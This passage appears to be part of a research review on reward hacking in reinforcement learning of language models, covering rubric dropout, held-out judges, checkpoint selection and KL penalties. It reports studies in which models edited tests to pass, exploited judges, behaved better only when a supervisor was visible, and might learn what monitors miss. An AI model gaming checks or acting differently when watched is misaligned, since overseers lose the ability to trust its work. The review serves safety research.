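Some other errors spread much less. When a judge accepted a particular wrong answer, the policy learned to give it for that question, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A preference for long answers carried over in all eight runs that tested it. Varying the judges should therefore matter most for errors about a kind of question or a style of answer, as long as the judges don't all make them. The refusals aren't evidence of reward-seeking, since a simple rule about former states would produce them.

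### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tested randomized grading, but varied the criteria instead of the judge. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. A model judge graded each answer against a rubric, and at every training step the researchers left a random share of the criteria out of the reward. Every attempt at the same prompt was scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. Every 20 steps, a stronger "gold" judge, which was never used to score answers for training, graded the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks.

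In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the gold judge's score rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter models' average gold scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Criteria left out at each step | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
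| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline in gold scores. Peak gold scores were similar with and without it, and on the science questions the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without. For the smallest model, 50% dropout didn't improve the late medical score. In the main medical experiment, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

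The ten-grader calculation can't explain these gains. If the criteria have equal weights, a random subset of them gives an answer the same score on average as the full rubric, so dropout doesn't change which behavior has the highest expected reward. Yang and colleagues point out that dropout adds noise, most of all to the reward of answers whose advantage depends on one criterion. They suggest this noise makes the model slower to learn superficial tricks, such as opening every answer with a neat summary to look well organized, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The benefit lasted through two full passes over the training data, so dropout did more than briefly delay the decline.

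Near-duplicate criteria can cause the problem of shared errors within a single rubric. If three criteria all reward neat formatting and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time, so neat formatting still earns reward on most steps. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria as a group, gold scores improved further in both subjects and at every model size.

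There is less evidence about rotating judges. *AgentTune* (2026), a framework for training agents that use tools, includes a defense that draws the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that a policy can't fit one fixed prompt. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of rotating either prompts or whole judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge, which might suit such an experiment. Researchers could give some judges in a pool the same bias and others different ones, then see which biases the policy learns to exploit.

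### What evaluators outside training have found

A held-out evaluator lets researchers detect hacking that doesn't show up in the training score. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a program that tests the solution in another. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded models for passing the test, but a model could also pass by changing the puzzle or the test. They separately checked the arithmetic against the original puzzle but never used this check as a reward.

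Two of the eight models learned to cheat in this setup. The researchers then finetuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which involved cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 7B then cheated in 96% of its final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did. A developer who watched only the test results would have thought that Qwen was solving nearly every puzzle.

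*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) applies a similar design to competitive programming, where a leaky evaluator determines the reward and a strict one is used only for auditing.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses text versions of small grid games that have both an observed reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it earns points for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction. After reinforcement learning on the observed reward, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth on a single arrow. They earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward, whereas completing laps would have earned roughly 50 points of hidden reward.

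In another game, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward penalizes the shortcut either way. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward, though the researchers stopped these runs before they had fully converged. Two of the three runs with the smaller model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. These rounded figures give a gap of about 15 points for both models, although Çağatan and Zhao say the gap narrowed in the larger one. An observed reward of 40 is close to the maximum, which suggests that the larger model had mostly learned to avoid the shortcut when it could see the supervisor.

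The models showed no such gap before training, which Çağatan and Zhao take as evidence that reinforcement learning produced it. But the untrained models did so badly on every game that a gap could hardly have appeared. The researchers attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models found an easy source of reward early and never tried the safer strategy. Prompting the models to explore delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. The hidden measure showed the failure but couldn't correct it, because it wasn't used in training.

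Failing hidden tests can also be a sign of incompetence rather than hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features in ways the specification requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

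Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which memorized the test inputs, clearly is reward hacking. But weaker models had larger gaps, and a weak model may fail to make features work together simply because this is difficult. Held-out tests can also miss reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), another reward-hacking benchmark, found three cases in which a coding agent's shortcut passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the general problem.

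### When the held-out judge has the same weaknesses

A better training judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a separate panel of judges checked the criteria that the training judge newly credited a policy with meeting during training. With a strong training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of these in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, and the share didn't rise over time. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that with a weak medical judge, wrongly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65% of the new ones.

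A held-out judge can miss hacking altogether if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used them to train policies, and kept gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the gold score eventually fell as the training score rose.

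When the small judges did reason first, the policies earned very high gold scores. But the researchers read the outputs and found that these policies had learned a formula that misled judges without doing what users asked. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training either. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, one of the policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

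A gold judge is more informative if it works differently from the training judge. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checking program and a separate model judge. With only one outside measure, researchers can't distinguish its random errors from an error that all the training judges share.

### Serving an imagined panel

Hidden and randomized graders, like graders that are hard to guess, can reduce hacking without penalizing reward-seeking. In the ten-grader example, when the draw is hidden, a reward-seeking policy that expects most graders to catch the exploit works honestly. It gets the same reward, 0.6, as a policy that follows an honest heuristic.

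Mallen's essay for Redwood Research makes a similar argument about work that is hard to check. He expects a fitness-seeking model to guess how someone might check its work, then try to do well across those possible checks. A varied panel of graders could broaden these guesses and improve the work. But the model would still have little reason to fix a subtle error in safety research if it thought no likely grader would notice.

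The late o3 checkpoint didn't always behave well even when the prompt stated that an audit was almost certain, so a model may also discount the checks that developers describe. None of the experiments with rubrics or judge panels tested what the policies believed about their graders. Running the contrastive test on models trained with and without rubric dropout would show whether dropout reduces reward-seeking as well as hacking.

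### How an evaluator stops being held out

An evaluator that never supplies a reward can still influence a model if developers use its scores to choose a checkpoint. Suppose developers save 16 checkpoints of equal quality and score each with a held-out evaluator whose random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If they release the highest-scoring checkpoint, its score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. If the checkpoints also differ in how well they fool the evaluator, the developers may choose one that is especially good at fooling it.

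Choosing among a few checkpoints optimizes against an evaluator much less than thousands of training updates do. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the selected candidate's score overstates its quality grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But developers also choose between training methods and settings, and a company that set its dropout rate by comparing gold scores, as in the rubric experiment, would need a different judge to measure the result without bias.

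Rejecting models that fail a test also makes the test less useful for judging the models that remain. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are reward-seeking, and an evaluator reliably exposes 16 of them. If the developers discard those 16, the proportion of reward-seeking models falls from 20% to about 5%. But all 84 remaining models now pass the evaluator, including the 4 reward-seeking ones it can't detect.

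Mallen worries that if developers do this repeatedly, they may select for models that hack their rewards in training but look well behaved on inspection. Such a model has to satisfy both the grader and the inspectors, so this selection could favor models that deliberately balance the two to get deployed, including schemers.

Evaluators can also influence training through the data. Khalifa and colleagues kept only example solutions that passed the flawed test, so cheating examples got into the finetuning data before reinforcement learning began. They could have removed these with the separate arithmetic check, but that check would then have influenced the model's training. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge never scored the policy during training, but it was used to train the judges that did.

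Feedback from real use can lose its independence in the same way. At first, user complaints and monitoring reports may reveal problems that the training graders missed. If the company then trains the model on this feedback, users and monitors become graders too, and the model may learn to recognize and exploit some of them, as models did with the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study.

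Mallen expects training on deployment feedback to remove the misbehavior developers notice but not the motive behind it, leaving subtler misbehavior. If developers train against a monitor's reports, for example, the model may learn what the monitor doesn't catch. He offers no experiment to support this, and the training might sometimes change the motive as well. To tell whether it had, developers would need an evaluator that had not influenced the training data, the monitor or the choice of model.

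## Holding the model close to its starting behavior

Developers can limit how far training moves a model, whatever its graders reward, usually with a KL penalty. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A weak penalty may do almost nothing to stop a rare tendency to seek reward from becoming common. A strong one can keep it rare, but can also stop the model from learning new skills.

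### The penalized objective

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model writes output y, and π(y) the probability that the policy writes it. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))].

Both averages are over the policy's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the policy matches the reference model exactly. Its unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

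*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy under this objective. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint. It then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β · (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

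where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results.

Now suppose that the reference model seeks reward in a share p₀ of its attempts. As in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking attempts earn s and all others earn h. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives the odds of reward-seeking under the best policy:

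p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp((s − h)/β).

If training doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting behavior, the log-odds of reward-seeking keep rising for as long as reward-seeking earns more reward. A penalty stops them after they have risen by (s − h)/β.

### An illustration

Suppose the reference model seeks reward in 0.1% of its attempts, and that those attempts earn a reward of 0.9 while the rest earn 0.7.

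| β | Factor that multiplies the odds | Share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 786 | 44% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 96% |

Making the penalty five times weaker takes reward-seeking from a curiosity to the normal behavior, because β is inside an exponential.

These figures assume that training can change how often the policy takes each approach, but not how well either approach works. If 0.9 and 0.7 are pass rates on a pass/fail test, a sufficiently flexible policy could instead learn to produce only the passing attempts of both kinds. The share of reward-seeking would then rise only to about 0.13%, even with a very weak penalty, because 0.9 is only about 1.3 times 0.7. Real training probably falls somewhere between these cases.

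The penalty can fail because it may be small even for a complete switch to reward-seeking. The switch with the smallest penalty reproduces only the reference model's rare reward-seeking attempts, making each of them 1,000 times as likely. The divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats per attempt. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.14, less than the 0.2 in reward that reward-seeking gains. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which is more than the gain.

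Starting to reason about the grader adds the same amount to the total divergence however long the attempt is, because the policy can then continue just as the reference model would from that point. Over 10,000 tokens, 6.9 nats averages less than 0.001 nats per token. A change of style that adds 0.01 nats to every token adds 100 nats over the same length. The penalty therefore discourages a new writing style much more than a single decision to aim at the grader. If a training program averages the divergence over tokens instead of adding it up, that decision adds almost nothing to the penalty in a long attempt.

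### When both approaches earn the same

If reward-seeking attempts and other attempts earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the starting odds remain. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that lowering β doesn't make a rare solution more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one. They study this as a cause of low diversity, but here it can be an advantage. With accurate graders, training a reference model that seeks reward in 0.1% of attempts would produce a policy that also does so in 0.1% of attempts.

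A KL penalty can also preserve bad starting behavior. If an earlier stage of training left the reference model seeking reward in 60% of its attempts, training with perfect graders and a KL penalty would leave that share at 60%.

GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a method that raises the reward of rare but good solutions until they become as likely as common ones. A developer who uses it to encourage diversity risks encouraging reward seeking too, because a reward-seeking attempt with a high score would also count as a rare, good solution.

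### What penalties do against a flawed reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which found that gold scores rose and then fell, also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting policy. The effect was like stopping training early. At the same distance, the penalized policies also scored higher on the flawed reward model, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

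In their experiments, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL,

and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks when ln d = a/b − 1, so a better reward model allows more training before quality declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human preference data behind the reward model to this kind of law. Their version fits experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters closely.

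A KL budget is still a poor measure of how much a policy's behavior has changed. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny but well-targeted change can substantially alter behavior within a small budget. The 6.9-nat switch is an example.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's outputs mistakenly gets a reward of 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand attempts raises its average reward by about 1 while diverging from the starting model by only 0.006 nats. With still rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence, while its outputs are on average no more useful than before.

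If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty enough can make policies as useful as one likes, provided usefulness has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, so they don't think the KL penalty alone can explain why training on flawed reward models has worked so far.

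They also point out that limiting the size of the reward prevents this kind of failure. A test suite that gives a reward of 0 or 1 is therefore safe from it. But the rewards in the illustration were also between 0 and 1, and reward-seeking still took over when the penalty was weak.

### Penalizing where a policy ends up

A penalty on differences between an agent's actions and its reference model's at each step can fail to reflect how much one step matters. For example, a coding agent might differ only in a single command that edits the test file, but every later step then takes place in a changed workspace.

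Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing changes in the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. Designers of a traffic simulation, for example, might reward average speed because it goes with short commutes when people drive normally. Optimizing for speed can take the policy into situations where higher speed no longer goes with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when this leaves the true reward lower than it was under the original policy.

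They also replace the KL divergence with another measure, called χ² (chi-squared). For a policy that changes its share of reward-seeking from p₀ to p, it is

χ² = (p − p₀)² / (p₀ · (1 − p₀)).

If a policy goes from showing a behavior 0.1% of the time to always showing it, the χ² divergence is 999 and the KL divergence is 6.9. If the behavior began at one in a million, χ² would be about a million and the KL divergence only 13.8. A χ² penalty therefore penalizes a policy much more heavily than a KL penalty does when a very rare behavior becomes normal.

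Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty of this kind guarantees an improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the stand-in is more closely correlated with the true reward. They tested penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human preferences. Penalizing changes in occupancy gave higher true reward than the standard penalty in all four. The standard penalty was hard to tune in some of them because it either allowed hacking or prevented useful learning. The χ² version also tended to be less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

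Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty on occupancy also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, so changing what the penalty covers isn't enough if it still uses KL. A penalty on occupancy may also add little for a model that only writes text, because its state is the text so far, and changing what it writes already changes the states it visits.

### Dropping the penalty or moving its anchor

Many experiments use no KL penalty at all. Gao and colleagues set theirs to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs because it widened the gap between the scores. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the runs that started from ordinary instruction-tuned models had no penalty, while those that started from models finetuned on synthetic documents had a penalty of 0.01. In the illustration, a penalty of 0.01 would allow reward-seeking in practically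 every attempt. (The values aren't directly comparable, because training programs scale rewards and count divergence differently.)

Another option is to reset the reference by replacing it with a recent checkpoint. The penalty then no longer counts changes the model has already made. This can let a long training run keep improving, but it also lets unwanted changes accumulate. In the illustration, if each stage of training with β = 0.1 reaches its optimum before the next reset, every stage multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 7.4.

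| Stages completed | Share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 96% |

Five stages at β = 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one at β = 0.02. A developer who measured only the divergence within each stage would see a small change every time. They could measure the total change by keeping the original model for comparison.

Some algorithms, including the proximal policy optimization that Gao and colleagues used, discourage each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself. This slows training down but doesn't keep the policy close to the original model. Gao and colleagues found that it seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, but they don't know why.

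### How far training moves without a penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on math, science questions and tool use, either by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or by imitation of given answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities and had moved less from the original model.

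The difference came from whether the model learned from its own answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which it was already fairly likely to produce. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers also kept it close to its starting behavior, but training it on other models' right and wrong answers did not.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with pass/fail rewards leads to the always-passing policy closest to the original model. If the policy is flexible enough, it keeps the original model's passing attempts in their original proportions, as in the case where reward-seeking rose only to 0.13%. But if a task can't be passed honestly, every policy that always passes must cheat, including the closest one. Their experiments measured forgetting, not reward hacking.

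In practice, training doesn't always keep those proportions. In small simulated problems, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied the starting share of hacked responses relative to correct ones. With a starting share of 0.1, training improved correctness. With 0.3, correctness rose and then fell as the hacked share grew, and with 0.5, correctness fell throughout. The automatic checker accepted both kinds of response, so hacked responses could become more common without earning a higher reward.

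One reason is that a model uses the same weights for every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained models with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers, and varied how many prompts accepted the same one while the overall rate of false acceptances stayed the same. Hacking rose when more prompts shared a wrong answer, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A trick that works on many prompts can therefore spread even if it is rare on any single prompt.

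### Tests against hacking and broad misalignment

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) mathematically analyzes training with an unreliable checker. Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up either entirely good or entirely bad, depending on how well the checker distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Any penalty above zero prevents complete collapse, but as the penalty weakens, the policy can get arbitrarily close to entirely bad. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results fall further from the ideal as the reward's errors grow and the penalty shrinks.

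The most detailed recent experiment concerns broad misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty of 0.1. They then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions similar to those in training.

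| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Similar questions, no penalty | Similar questions, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90% in every case, but it cut the harmful behavior the model had directly learned by only 31% to 62%. These models learned by imitation, and each figure comes from a single run. If the penalty works the same way in reinforcement learning, it might do more to stop a learned hack from spreading into wider misbehavior than to stop the hack itself.

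The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that even a little further training without the penalty let the misalignment spread.

Developers can hold a policy close to human examples instead of its own reference model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines automatically checked rewards with human demonstrations and a second network called a discriminator. On the puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, where a model can cheat by changing the test, hacking appeared briefly around step 30 of training and then fell to almost zero. Training on the demonstrations alone or the discriminator alone also produced little hacking, but didn't make the model much better at the puzzles. According to the paper, the combined method won't always prevent hacking.

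### The cost to capability

A KL penalty discourages useful changes to the model as well as harmful ones. In *Right in the Right Way*, a stronger penalty kept the model's writing closer to human text but limited its gains in reward. Removing the penalty allowed larger gains, but the writing moved further from human text.

Kaczér and colleagues found that how much the KL penalty hinders learning depends on how unusual the new task is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to simplify algebraic expressions in which symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary finetuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did no harm and perhaps helped slightly. In a small reinforcement learning test on math problems, a 3-billion-parameter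 model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one.

Mixing in ordinary, harmless examples gave better overall results. These examples were chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. Adding 5% more data in this way reduced general misalignment by an average of 94% and still let the model learn the swapped algebra.

The formula shows when one penalty can allow a new skill and still hold back reward-seeking. A rare behavior takes over half of all attempts when β is about

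(extra reward) / ln(1/p₀).

In the illustration, this is 0.2/6.9, or about 0.03. Now suppose the same model must also learn a programming technique that it uses in one attempt in a million. The technique earns 1 on tasks where everything else earns 0, so its threshold is 1/13.8, or about 0.07. A penalty of 0.05 would let the model learn the technique almost completely while keeping reward-seeking at about 5%.

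There may be no such value of β if the tasks also include some that the model can't solve honestly. If reward-seeking earns 0.9 on those tasks and everything else earns 0, reward-seeking becomes the dominant behavior on them once β falls below about 0.13. Any penalty weak enough to let the model learn the technique would then let it cheat on those tasks. Removing them, or fixing their graders, would make a moderate penalty much more useful.

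### Changing the starting point

Developers can also lower p₀ before reinforcement learning begins. In Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seeking, Mallen suggests training the model on documents about how it should behave, such as the developers' written specification. This would make the intended motives more salient and the model less likely to try reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

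Suppose the documents cut the illustration's starting rate of reward-seeking from 0.1% to 0.01%. With β = 0.1, the final share also falls tenfold, from 0.7% to 0.07%. But with β = 0.02, it falls only from 96% to 69%. In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also needs more environments to take over when its starting rate is lower.

Mallen thinks this approach becomes less effective as companies do more reinforcement learning, because the training can remove more of the properties that get low reward. In the equations without a penalty, cutting the odds of reward-seeking tenfold lowers the log-odds by only 2.3, and training can eventually reverse any such reduction as long as reward-seeking earns more. How well the documents' effect survives training therefore depends partly on the graders, because training is much less likely to remove the intended conduct if it earns just as much as reward-seeking.

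In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how training a model on documents affects what it learns later. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to hack without becoming more broadly misaligned. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and its instructions included hints about how to cheat.

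Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke favorably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved more of its own hacked answers. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. It also learned to hack faster. In models not trained on the documents, an inoculation prompt prevented the wider misalignment.

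Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between hacking and bad behavior. When the researchers instead used documents to link hacking with particular ethical views that the model had no reason to connect with it, models that learned to hack did adopt those views. If they're right, documents about intended conduct may work better when they add something new than when they contradict what the model learned in pretraining. They also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, which found that the effects of training on alignment documents often didn't last through later training.

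Developers could combine the two methods by training on the documents first and then using the resulting model as the reference for a KL penalty. The penalty would slow the loss of what the documents taught. It would also preserve any side effects, such as the misalignment that Jose and Stastny's model showed on one of their tests before any reinforcement learning. Developers should therefore test the resulting model before using it as the reference.
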